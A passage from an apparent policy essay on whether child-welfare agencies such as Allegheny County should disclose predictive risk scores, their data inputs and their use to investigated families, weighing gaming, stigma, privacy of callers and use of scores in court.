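Parents also usually can't contest a score before the screener decides. The decision may take less than an hour, and warning a dangerous parent could put the child at risk. A later correction is still useful, because people often report the same family again and the family's records affect the next score.

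The danger of gaming is limited, because a parent can't change past reports or jail records. Dalton's concern is more serious, because a parent can avoid drug treatment. But parents may do so even if they only suspect that the county is watching. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that some clients had asked whether the system was surveilling them because they used public assistance. Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling*, makes the same point about a separate Allegheny programme that offers families voluntary services. People form theories about how a system works even without knowing the details, so secrecy doesn't prevent this harm.

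Accurate information could correct some of those theories. In 2018 the county reported that for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families without benefits had. The Associated Press reported that a later version of the tool stopped using data on welfare and food stamps. A parent who then gave up food stamps to improve the score would have lost the help without improving the score. No study seems to have measured whether disclosure discourages families from using services, but a county that starts sharing scores could compare drug treatment use before and after.

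Stigma depends on who else learns the score. A letter telling a mother her family's score doesn't label her in front of her neighbours, but her former partner might use it in a custody dispute, or a landlord might ask to see it. The score could also frighten her if the letter doesn't explain what chance of child removal it represents.

Whether the score should be used in court is a harder question. Frank recalled hearing a social worker discuss a mother's risk score in court around 2018, though county officials said they couldn't imagine how that could happen. Trail's experiment suggests that a high score can sway a judge's view of a removal. If parents alone could bring their scores into court, those with low scores would, and judges would assume the others had high ones. A rule that keeps the score out of removal hearings therefore has to apply to both sides, while still letting a family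 use the score to challenge the screening decision.

### Separating the fact, the inputs and the score

Agencies can decide separately whether to tell families that a tool was used, what data it drew on and what score it gave, but they often treat these as a single choice.

Telling investigated families that the agency used a scoring tool carries little risk, because it doesn't reveal the score. Parents who aren't told have no reason to ask for anything more. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use one of the listed high-risk systems to help make decisions about them.

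The inputs are the most useful information for correcting errors, but also the most sensitive. The model uses records about everyone on the report, so a full list could reveal a father's drug treatment to the mother or help her work out who called the hotline. The agency could show each adult their own records and remove anything that identifies a caller. An independent reviewer could check the rest, as the CJEU requires when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

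The score is less useful for finding a mistake, but a family needs it to judge how seriously the agency took the family's records. The agency could provide it on request once the investigation has ended, along with the probability and the average for all reported children. It should release the score as it stood on the day of the decision, because a recalculated score may use records that didn't exist then.

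Even with all this information, a family can't tell whether the score changed the decision in its own case. The closest evidence would be a note of the screener's judgement of the call, written before the score appeared. An agency that keeps this note, and the screener's reason for any later change, can show both to a family's lawyer or a court.
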